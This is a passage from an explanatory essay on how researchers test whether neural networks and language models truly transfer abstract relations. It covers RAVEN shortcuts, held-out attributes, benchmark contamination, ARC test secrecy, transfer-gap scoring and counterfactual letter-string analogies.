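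Spratley compared the two versions using puzzles with three-by-three grids of shapes, and gave networks different amounts of information.

| What the network could see | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| One choice at a time | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| All eight choices together | 79.3% | 13.7% |
| The unfinished row, with one choice at a time | 66.2% | 38.2% |
| The whole matrix, with one choice at a time | 80.0% | 83.8% |

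A network given only the answer choices did almost as well on RAVEN as one given the whole matrix, but its accuracy on I-RAVEN was close to chance.

The 43.3% came from another shortcut, because a network that receives one choice at a time cannot compare the choices to find the most typical. Most rules require the shapes within a panel to match in size, colour or type, and the changes RAVEN used to create wrong answers often broke the match. A panel whose shapes matched was therefore more likely to be right. The repair removed this cue as well.

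The 38.2% accuracy for the unfinished row is harder to judge because some of these answers may come from sensible reasoning. Two panels of the same size are a good reason to expect a third. Accuracy fell to 21% on puzzles where three attributes followed the "each value appears once" rule, which a solver can hardly work out without a complete row. Still, a solver can sometimes answer correctly without the comparison between rows that makes the puzzle an analogy.

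Networks given the whole puzzle vary widely in their I-RAVEN scores. CoPINet, which compares the choices with one another and had done well on RAVEN, reached only 46%. Several later networks have passed 95%, according to their makers, so the shortcut is not the only way to do well on these puzzles.

### Holding out a relation from an attribute

A network that uses the matrix may still have learned something narrower than the abstraction. It might have learned one rule for sizes that increase along a row and another for colours that get darker, but no general rule for increase. This would not lower its score on ordinary test puzzles, where every rule is familiar.

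Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) tested for this at DeepMind before RAVEN existed, in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*. They wrote a program that builds each matrix from one to four triples, each consisting of a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, the triple (progression, shape, colour) means that shapes get steadily darker or lighter. Some relations are logical, such as XOR, which puts a feature in the third panel if exactly one of the first two has it. The objects are shapes and lines, and 29 triples are possible. Because the researchers controlled the triples, they could leave some out of the 1.2 million training puzzles and put them in the test.

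Their best network, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), compares panels in pairs and scores each of the eight choices separately. The table gives WReN's accuracy on new puzzles of the kind it trained on and on the test puzzles. The last column gives the test accuracy of PoNG, a later network from *Generalization and Knowledge Transfer in Abstract Visual Reasoning Models* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2024).

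| Condition | What is new in the test | WReN, familiar kind | WReN, test | PoNG, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Only the individual puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% | 98.1% |
| Interpolation | Sizes and colours in between those seen in training | 79.0% | 64.4% | 75.2% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | Familiar triples in new pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 97.7% |
| Held-out triples | Seven of the 29 triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 46.1% |
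| Held-out line type | Any relation among types of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| Held-out shape colour | Any relation among colours of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| Extrapolation | Sizes and colours from the half of the range not seen in training | 69.3% | 17.2% | 19.9% |

WReN could recombine familiar triples to some extent. But when it had learned relations only in other attributes and had to find one in the colours of shapes, it got one answer in eight right, the same as guessing. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They also warn against comparing test scores between conditions, because some test sets may be harder than others. The difference between WReN's two scores in the same row is a better guide, although those puzzles are not perfectly matched either.

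The researchers also trained WReN to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as to choose an answer. This raised its ordinary accuracy to 76.9% and its accuracy on new pairs of triples to 56.3%. Accuracy stayed at 13.0% on held-out shape colours and fell slightly, to 15.5%, on extrapolation.

Some of these failures may not be failures of abstraction. Barrett and colleagues suggest that in the extrapolation condition the network may have been unable to perceive sizes and colours outside the range it had seen. In the shape-colour condition, it may have learned to ignore the colour of shapes. That colour never followed a rule in training and could vary at random as a distraction, so ignoring it would have helped. A person who notices a pattern in the colours can drop such a habit at once, but WReN had no further training in which to unlearn it.

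Later work shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the other generalisation tests. By 2020, Jahrens and Martinetz had raised ordinary accuracy from 62.6% to 98.0% in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*. PoNG does equally well, handles new pairs of triples almost perfectly and gets nearly half of the held-out triples right. But on held-out shape colours, it is no better than WReN was in 2018.

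### Attributeless-I-RAVEN

Training on DeepMind's puzzles takes a lot of computing power, so many researchers moved to RAVEN and its repaired versions, which are much smaller. These datasets had no similar way to withhold a relation from an attribute during training. *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) added one with Attributeless-I-RAVEN. Each of its four main regimes holds out one attribute: colour, size, shape, or position (which also covers the number of objects). In training, the held-out attribute stays constant along each row. In the test, it follows one of the other three rules, which training applied only to other attributes.

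They trained 13 networks under the same settings, with 42,000 training puzzles for each regime. The table shows six of them, plus PoNG from the 2024 study for comparison.

| Network | I-RAVEN | Colour held out | Position held out | Size held out | Shape held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 90.9% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 54.3% | 44.3% |
| Rel-Base | 89.6% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 51.1% | 44.1% |
| SCL | 83.4% | 65.1% | 76.7% | 65.6% | 49.5% |
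| MRNet | 86.7% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 20.6% | 19.4% |
| CoPINet | 43.2% | 32.5% | 41.3% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| WReN | 18.4% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| PoNG (2024) | 95.9% | 80.3% | 79.3% | 73.5% | 59.4% |

Odouard and Mitchell tested two networks, MRNet and SCL, on new "sameness" and "progression" puzzles. The networks' scores differ by only three points on I-RAVEN, but by 45 points when size is held out. SCL transfers more of what it learns, possibly because it applies the same small relation-finding module to every attribute. Yet even SCL solved 95.9% of new puzzles when shape stayed constant, as in training, and only 49.5% when it varied. In a harder test that held out both colour and shape, no network solved more than 32%.

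Mid-range scores may overstate transfer. I-RAVEN's wrong answers differ from the right one in up to three attributes, with two possible values for each. Spratley points out that a solver who knows the right value of one attribute can rule out four choices, and one who knows two can rule out six. A network that handled every familiar attribute perfectly but could only guess the held-out one could therefore narrow the choices to two and be right half the time. It would do better on puzzles whose choices did not differ in the held-out attribute. So SCL's 49.5% with shape held out need not involve any transfer, although it could also reflect some transfer combined with mistakes on the familiar attributes.

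In the position regime, the objects cannot move in four of the seven layouts, so nothing changes between training and test. The networks were close to perfect there. If SCL got every problem in those four layouts right, its overall score of 76.7% would imply about 46% on the three layouts that test transfer.

However, some of the networks might have done better with more careful training. Małkiński and Mańdziuk did not tune the settings for each one. CPCNet, for example, reached only 70% on I-RAVEN under their settings, whereas its developers reported 98.5%.

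Neither these tests nor DeepMind's included people solving the same puzzles, so it is hard to know how large a drop to expect. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, compared networks with people on a simpler task. The solver sees a row of three panels and chooses which of two other rows follows the same rule. They trained networks to recognise 35 rules, then tested them on five others, each a new combination of a relation and an attribute. In DeepMind's held-out puzzles, a network can sometimes rely on familiar triples that appear alongside the new ones, but here it could not.

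SCL made errors on 26.8% of the items and 25 people recruited online on 27.0%, where guessing would give 50%. SCL and the participants also tended to have trouble with the same rules. At least one network can therefore apply relations to new attributes about as well as people in a task like this. But SCL had trained on 400,000 rows, and the participants had no such training. The task is also easier in one respect, since choosing the more similar row does not require working out what a missing panel should contain.

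### Does this apply to general-purpose models?

An obvious objection is that all of these networks trained on a single type of puzzle. Barrett and colleagues accept that their networks faced a very different problem from people who take a Raven test. The networks saw only a few relations and attributes in a huge number of similar puzzles, whereas a person brings ideas from everyday life and may know about progressions from watching plants grow or interest build up in a bank account. In its summary of the study, *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, DeepMind explained that it had no way to give networks this kind of experience, so it measured transfer from one set of puzzles to another.

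Today's general-purpose models train on much of the web, which probably includes things getting darker, larger or more numerous in many contexts. WReN's failure to find a progression in the colours of shapes is therefore no reason to think that these models can't find one. They also don't normally train on tens of thousands of RAVEN's answer sets, which is how the blind networks learned to pick the most typical choice, although a developer could train them on such puzzles. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat DeepMind's experiment with these models, because they cannot keep a triple out of such broad training data or easily check for contamination.

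The weakness in the tests themselves does carry over to language model benchmarks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment much like Spratley's. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the choices without seeing the question, and it reached high accuracy on several popular benchmarks.

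Models can also do well without such training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test of expert knowledge that uses images, without seeing the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports 51% on MMMU from the text alone, and 67% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. It explains that the wording may leave only one plausible answer, or the model may already have learned the fact. Recalling facts is a real ability, but a test of vision shouldn't measure it.

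The closest parallel to RAVEN is in tests whose questions come from templates. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* reports that training a model on the text of two such tests, without the images, raised its accuracy on held-out questions by 18 and 13 points. The same training helped little on MMMU. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B got every item right without images on a multiple-choice task about volume that always used the same layout. On other tasks in that study, removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 points.

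Test makers can avoid the problem. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, gave its 522 tasks to GPT-6 Astra with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks in at least one of three attempts but only four in all three, and many of the passes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

A blind test of this kind would have revealed RAVEN's flaw but not the narrow rules that WReN seems to have learned. A network with separate rules for size and colour and a network with a general concept of increase both need to see the matrix, so both would fail the blind test and pass the ordinary one. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to test the relation on something new or, with a language model, can ask it to state the rule it used.

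## What counts as new to a model trained on much of the web?

DeepMind could be sure that relations among the colours of shapes were new to WReN, because it had made the training puzzles itself. Outsiders have no such assurance about a commercial language model, because its developer rarely publishes the training data. Training also happens in stages, so a test item could enter with the web text, the later worked examples, or the problems where the developer rewards the model for right answers.

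Developers can also be wrong about their own data. The makers of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, try to filter out copies of test items. But in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in the material for the reward stage. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles on which the makers had reported a score. The makers have since corrected the mistake.

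For most current models, a tester who calls an item out-of-distribution is guessing about training data they have not seen. The guess is easier to judge if the tester says what is supposed to be new about the item.

### Four kinds of novelty

| What is new | Letter strings | Coloured grids |
|---|---|---|
| The item | pqr, after training on abc and ijk | Another puzzle with a familiar rule, in different colours and positions |
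| The parameter range | A run of ten letters, after training on runs of three | Larger grids than any in training |
| The rule family | "Reverse the string", after training on "replace the last letter with the next one" | A rule that no training puzzle used |
| The domain | The same relation between musical notes | The same rule in a story or a machine |

Analogical transfer requires the relation to stay the same, which it can when the item, range or domain is new. A new rule family changes the relation, so it tests whether the solver can learn a rule from a few examples. ARC puzzles test this ability, and the only transfer they require is from the example grids to the test grid.

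Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, included several of these levels in one experiment. They used ARC-TGI, a collection of 461 programs that each generate puzzles from one type of rule. For example, one program makes puzzles in which separate horizontal bars join into a vertical stack, and the number, length and colour of the bars vary between puzzles. They trained three small models on these puzzles: Qwen3-1.7B, T5Gemma (about 2 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5-MoE (about 14 billion, of which 2.7 billion are active at a time). These models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, but they are small enough to train repeatedly, and the study includes more than 1,000 runs.

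The easiest level used new puzzles from programs that had also supplied training puzzles. The best average accuracies were 54.4% for Qwen3, 32.8% for Qwen1.5-MoE and 21.1% for T5Gemma. Qwen3 did well on roughly 50 of the 191 programs, but it failed almost every puzzle from many of the others.

On ARC's original evaluation puzzles, the same three models scored at most 3.5%, 2.75% and 2.0% across several points in their training. But these puzzles are harder as well as new, so the drop does not measure the effect of novelty alone. A test with unfamiliar ARC-TGI programs would have isolated that effect better. The researchers describe such a test but report no score for it, and none of their tests goes beyond coloured grids.

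Their cleanest test varied only grid size. They trained one version of each model on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells and another on grids larger than 16 by 16, using the same 123 programs for both, and tested each version on both sizes.

| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
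| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45.0% |

Qwen3's transfer gap (accuracy in the familiar setting minus accuracy in the new one) is 44.2 points after training on small grids and 13.6 points after training on large ones. T5Gemma's gaps are 58.5 and −11.1 points, so the version trained on large grids apparently did better in the new setting than in the familiar one.

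The likely explanation is that small grids are easier, since models read a grid as text and a large grid makes a longer text. Comparing two versions of a model, one trained on small grids and one on large, on the same size of grid removes this effect. On small grids, the T5Gemma trained on large grids scored 19.4 points below the one trained on small grids. On large grids, the one trained on small grids scored 28.0 points below the other. By this measure, every model does worse on the size it wasn't trained on, whether small or large, and T5Gemma's losses are similar to those of Qwen1.5-MoE (16.7 and 29.7 points). However, the comparison needs two copies of a model with different training, which nobody outside the company can make for a commercial model. A tester with only one copy must show in some other way that the familiar and unfamiliar items are equally hard, for instance by giving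 both to people.

Addition has a similar problem with range. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. It got 76% of new sums in that range right but none with 21 or 22 digits. When the researchers added a signal marking which column each digit belonged to, accuracy rose to 92% within the range, 73% at 21 or 22 digits and 34% at 23 or 24. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from difficulty lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues point out that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can add them.

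For rule families, the difficulty is deciding when two rules are different enough. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a practical test from the design of its latest benchmark, a collection of small games. Two games are probably too similar if a single program that solves both is at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each solution takes 300 lines and a single 280-line program handles both games, the second game adds little. Like Chollet's formula for intelligence, the test depends on finding the shortest programs. It compares the games with one another, not with a model's training data.

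### Contamination without copies

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that also appears in the test. For GPT-4, for instance, OpenAI looked for matches of 50 characters. This method finds copies but misses items that pose the same problem in different words.

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, their term for training examples from which a model could learn all it needs to solve a particular test item. In one pair, two differently written programs both flatten a nested list. The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its earlier data. They used one model to find close matches by representing the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, and a second model to judge the closest ones. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for at least 76%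 of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure how duplicates affect a score, the researchers then trained Olmo 3 on half of the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, either as exact copies or in reworded form. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those items and on the half the model had not seen. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score, so familiarity with the topic can't explain the gain. When duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the researchers' estimate of how common they are in real data, the gain on unseen items was still 10 or 11 points.

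The model had therefore learned something that helped with new MuSR items, but its score on TrueDetective, another collection of detective puzzles, stayed flat. This is only weak evidence that the benefit was limited to MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored about 28% on TrueDetective when guessing would give 24%, and the puzzles may have been too hard for a modest improvement to show. Better controls might reveal some wider benefit. Still, the result shows that practice at a particular test can raise a model's score on it even when none of the test's items have leaked.

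ARC should be harder to practise for, since every puzzle has its own rule. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could do it all the same:

1. Ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC format.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat until there are millions of puzzles.

If a model trains on enough puzzles, most of the hidden test puzzles will resemble something it has seen, even if none of them has leaked. The model then has much less to work out during the test.

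The organisers of ARC's annual competition think something like this has happened to the first two versions of the benchmark, and call it knowledge overfitting in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). A model that can reason may adapt to puzzles somewhat unlike those it knows, but only if its training covered the general area, and public ARC material provides that coverage. If the hidden puzzles are too similar to the public ones, the score partly reflects knowledge gained from that material.

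Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Language models receive ARC grids as arrays of digits, while people see the digits displayed as colours. The instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

It is hard to see how the model could have produced the colour code without ARC material in its training data, but how much the code helped is much less clear. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with programs and articles that use the code, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages without training on any generated puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the size of the effect or tell whether developers caused it on purpose. ARC Prize (2025) was equally cautious when it first announced the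 finding.

### Public, semi-private and private tests

Benchmark makers try to limit contamination by controlling who sees the items. ARC uses three levels of secrecy.

| Test set | Who has access | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Nothing; it shows people what the test is like | A model may have trained on the items and their solutions |
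| Semi-private | The organisers, and companies whose online models receive the items during testing | Learning the items from the web | A company could keep the items it receives |
| Private | The organisers and a few partners | Leaks through companies' servers as well | A developer can train on large numbers of similar items |

ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in its semi-private set and 120 in its private set. Leading commercial models run on their owners' computers, so the organisers test them on the semi-private set and accept a small risk that the puzzles leak. They use the private set to decide the competition.

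Keeping test items secret does nothing to solve the problem in the last row, because a developer can generate similar puzzles from the public ones alone. The foundation therefore concludes that hidden items should differ systematically from anything public. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, and the hidden games use mechanics that overlap little with those in the public games. The hidden games are also harder, so the difference between a model's public and hidden scores would not measure transfer alone.

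*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways to overfit. Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system with knowledge of the games it will be tested on, and keeping those games hidden prevents this. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training on similar games or by building useful strategies into the harness, the software around a model during a test. To discourage this, the official ranking gives every model the same short instructions and no harness. But the organisers can't inspect a company's training data, so a model that had practised on a million similar games would be ranked as if it were unprepared.

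### How to score transfer

A tester who can't rule out contamination can still measure its likely effect by pairing each familiar item with a new one that needs the same reasoning. Suppose there are *n* pairs. Let *b* be the number in which the model solves only the familiar item, and *c* the number in which it solves only the new one. Then

transfer gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*, with a standard error of √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

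A model tested on 200 pairs of familiar and new items might solve both items in 150 pairs, only the familiar item in 30, only the new one in 6 and neither in 14. It would then score 90% on the familiar items and 78% on the new ones, a gap of 12 points with a standard error of 2.9 points. If the same scores came from two unrelated sets of 200 items, the standard error would be 3.6 points, so pairing makes the estimate more precise as well as fairer.

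The gap should also account for guessing. If guessing succeeds with probability *g*, a model with accuracy *A* has achieved (*A* − *g*)/(1 − *g*) of the possible improvement over chance. On two-choice questions, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% is a fall from 80% to 20% of that improvement. In one experiment, Barman and colleagues stated a geometrical rule, such as the condition for three points to lie on a line, and asked 500 yes-or-no questions about it. Qwen3-0.6B got 51.2% right, about the same as guessing, and its working was sound in only 8.6% of cases.

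Finally, the tester needs a control to show that the model can handle anything else that changed with the setting, such as a new notation. One such control is to ask which letter follows f in a reordered alphabet.

### The Kripkean challenge

Barman and colleagues' main experiment shows why these details matter. They named it after the philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed an argument of Wittgenstein's about following rules. In Kripke's example, someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Those answers therefore don't settle whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of items, even out-of-distribution ones, can't prove that a model has the intended rule. However, an answer of 125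 would rule out this version of quus.

Their practical suggestion is to ask the model for the rule and then have it use the rule somewhere new. They took 214 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and wrote a partner for each with a different story and different numbers but the same structure. In one source problem, Janet's 16 eggs a day are reduced by 3 that she eats and 4 that she bakes with, and she sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them for tests and calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The researchers scored three things:

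- **Direct solving.** The model answers the laboratory problem.
- **Abstraction.** The model reads the egg problem, with a letter assigned to each quantity, and writes a formula, here (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*.
- **Transfer.** The model receives its own formula and the laboratory's numbers, and calculates the answer, which is (347 − 53 − 89) × 17 = 3,485.

| Model | Direct solving | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
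| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% |
| Difference | 1.4 points | 15.0 points |

The models differ by 3 of the 214 problems at direct solving and by 32 at transfer. If the scores were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 2.8 and 3.8 percentage points, so the models are indistinguishable at direct solving but clearly different at transfer.

But 15.0 points is the difference between two models, and the table does not give a transfer gap for either of them because both columns cover the laboratory problem. Calculating a gap would also require the models' direct answers to the egg problem, which is the familiar one, since GSM8K is public and may well have been in the training data.

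The test also covers only part of what an analogy requires. It supplies the value of every letter, so the model doesn't have to retrieve the egg problem from memory or map the laboratory's numbers onto it. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of the new problems when it could choose its own method, so its lower score shows trouble with writing a formula and calculating from it, not an inability to cope with the new story.

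The researchers then enlarged the numbers until the largest in each problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's transfer score fell from 86.9% to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. In a control, Qwen3-32B had to solve the enlarged problems directly, with the same list of values but no formula. It scored 45.3%, almost the same as with the formula, which suggests that the difficulty was mostly in the arithmetic.

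All ten models in the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. They also chose the problems by hand, and no independent reader checked that the partners matched. The scores are therefore weak evidence about today's leading models, but the method would work equally well on them.

### Lessons from horses and infants

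Psychologists who study animals and babies have long had to test subjects who can't tell them what they have experienced or how they solve problems. Melanie Mitchell draws on this work in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026). The principles, which Mitchell also explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, are to watch for one's own tendency to see human qualities in machines, control for rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate how the system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study failures. Four of them bear directly on novelty.

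Mitchell considers controlling for rival explanations perhaps most important. In 1904 a German commission accepted that a horse named Clever Hans could do arithmetic, which he answered by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. Pfungst could test this without knowing how Hans had learned to do it, by removing the cues Hans would need. Similarly, a tester who suspects that a model is relying on familiar puzzles can change whatever makes them familiar.

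Matched items can also differ in ways the experimenters didn't intend, as small and large grids do. A 2007 study reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When it bounced only in the hindering scene, infants preferred the puppet that hindered. Further experiments challenged the bouncing explanation, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

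Odouard and Mitchell built their puzzles about sameness and boundaries by varying the items, and in *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* (2026) Mitchell repeats the advice to do so.

Failing a test doesn't prove that an ability is missing, because performance can fall short of competence. Infants under about nine months don't look for a hidden toy, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later psychologists suggested that they may know but forget, or fail to coordinate the search. The grid puzzles in Nishat and colleagues' study may be a similar case. Qwen1.5-MoE got 33.7% of them right when it had to write out the answer grid, and 59.0% when it had to write a Python program that would produce the grid. The model may have found some rules that it could not carry out cell by cell, although a programming language also supplies ready-made operations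 that could make the rules easier to find.

A model's failures can show what is familiar to it even when its training data are secret. Mitchell cites *Embers of Autoregression*, in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text than when it was a likely one, on tasks that were otherwise equivalent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but researchers can run the same comparison on newer ones. The result also suggests that novelty comes in degrees, since an item may have a familiar rule, format and range but require an unusual answer.

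## Can language models carry a letter-string rule to a new alphabet?

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how language models solve letter-string analogies. Some hold that the models apply a relation to new material, much as people do, while others hold that they do well only when the material resembles their training data. The researchers largely agree on the scores and mostly dispute which step of a problem the models get wrong.

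### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four kinds of analogy problem to text-davinci-003, then the newest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and compared its answers with people's. For every kind except the word analogies, those people were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The model had no special training for the tasks. The letter strings involved six kinds of change:

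| Change | Source | Target | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde | ijkl | ijklm |
| Successor | abcd → abce | ijkl | ijkm |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde | ijkl | hjkl |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde | ijkklm | ijklm |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde | ijkxm | ijklm |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde | kjmli | ijklm |

Harder problems had up to three more differences between source and target, such as doubled letters, reversed order or numbers in place of letters. GPT-3 was more accurate than the 57 students, with an odds ratio of 1.76. This would mean a success rate of about 64% for GPT-3 on a problem that half the students solved. Most of its advantage came from the simplest problems. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same problems.

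GPT-3 beat another 40 students on digit matrices, which are like Raven's puzzles with digits in place of shapes. It also matched or beat people on most sets of word analogies. Students did clearly better than GPT-3 at judging which of two stories was analogous to a third. In an informal trial with the fortress story, GPT-3 behaved like many of the Michigan students: it missed the converging-rays solution when irrelevant stories surrounded the useful one, and found it after a hint.

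Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. They could be confident that the digit matrices were new to the model because they had invented the format, but they could not be sure of this for the letter strings, since Hofstadter's problems appear on many web pages.

### Shuffling the alphabet

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had meanwhile proposed separating reasoning from recall with "counterfactual tasks", a term they introduced in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) for familiar tasks whose usual conditions have been changed. They reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about as well on the changed task as on the original, while a model whose procedure depends on the usual conditions should do worse. They tested GPT-4 and three other models on tasks such as deduction, programming and drawing. The models usually did better than guessing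 under the new conditions, but the researchers concluded that at least part of their skill depended on the usual conditions.

Hodel and West (2024) applied this idea to the letter strings in *Response*, first posted in 2023. They increased the interval, so that abcd became abcf and ijkl had to become ijkn. They also printed a shuffled alphabet above each problem and used its order in place of the usual one. They gave text-davinci-003 fifty problems of each type and had 121 students at the University of Washington solve 18 problems each.

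With both changes, GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on four of the six problem types, while the students did about as well as on the original problems. Those four types require the solver to find a new letter in the alphabet. GPT-3 did better on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which can be solved with letters already in the string.

Before testing any students, Hodel and West showed their problems to Taylor Webb, who expected people to find them much harder too. The students' scores contradicted this prediction, so the new problems were not simply harder for everyone. Hodel and West also questioned the significance of the similar pattern of difficulty in GPT-3 and the students. People may write fewer solutions to problems they find hard, so a model that learned from those solutions would struggle with the same problems.

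Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell varied the alphabet more gradually. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 of its letters, making seven alphabets at each level, and also wrote problems with lists of non-letter symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) first described the work, with 136 participants recruited online. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), published in a journal in 2025, increased the number of participants to 263. The table shows average accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

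| Further differences between source and target | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

(The last two rows include no symbol problems, and neither does GPT-3's score in the second row.)

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell as the alphabets became stranger, most of all on the symbols. People's accuracy also dropped substantially on symbol problems with one further difference. On the hardest problems, neither people nor models did much worse with a new alphabet, but both were already doing badly, so the small gap is little evidence that they can transfer the rule.

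Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could read the alphabets by printing one and asking which letter came after or before a given letter. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous letter 97% of the time when the reordering had moved at least one of the two letters. GPT-3.5 was correct 95% and 75% of the time, respectively. An inability to find neighbouring letters did not seem to explain the failures, at least for GPT-4.

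### Moved blanks and reworded stories

Lewis and Mitchell went on to test two other results from the original study. In the digit matrices, the missing cell had always been at the bottom right. They moved it to a random place in some puzzles, and in others they replaced the digits with symbols. For example, these two matrices follow the same rule, which is to add one at each step:

```
Usual position         Moved blank

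[2] [3] [4]            [2] [3] [4]
[3] [4] [5]            [3] [ ] [5]
[4] [5] [ ]            [4] [5] [6]
```

They tested 301 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| | Original digits | Moved blank | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models were more accurate than people on the original puzzles, but their accuracy fell 33 points when the blank moved. In a separate check, GPT-4 located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it had not just overlooked the change. GPT-3.5 located it in only six. Replacing digits with symbols made little difference, although the symbol puzzles left out progressions because symbols have no natural order. The models therefore coped with unfamiliar symbols when they didn't have to learn an order for them.

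The story test used 18 sets from earlier work by Gentner and colleagues. Each set has a source story and two candidate stories that share characters and events with each other, but only one candidate has the same causes and effects as the source. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 sets when the right story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. Webb and colleagues' data showed a similar bias, with 16 correct when the right story came first and 11 when it came second. The roughly 240 people in Lewis and Mitchell's sample were right 78% of the time in either order.

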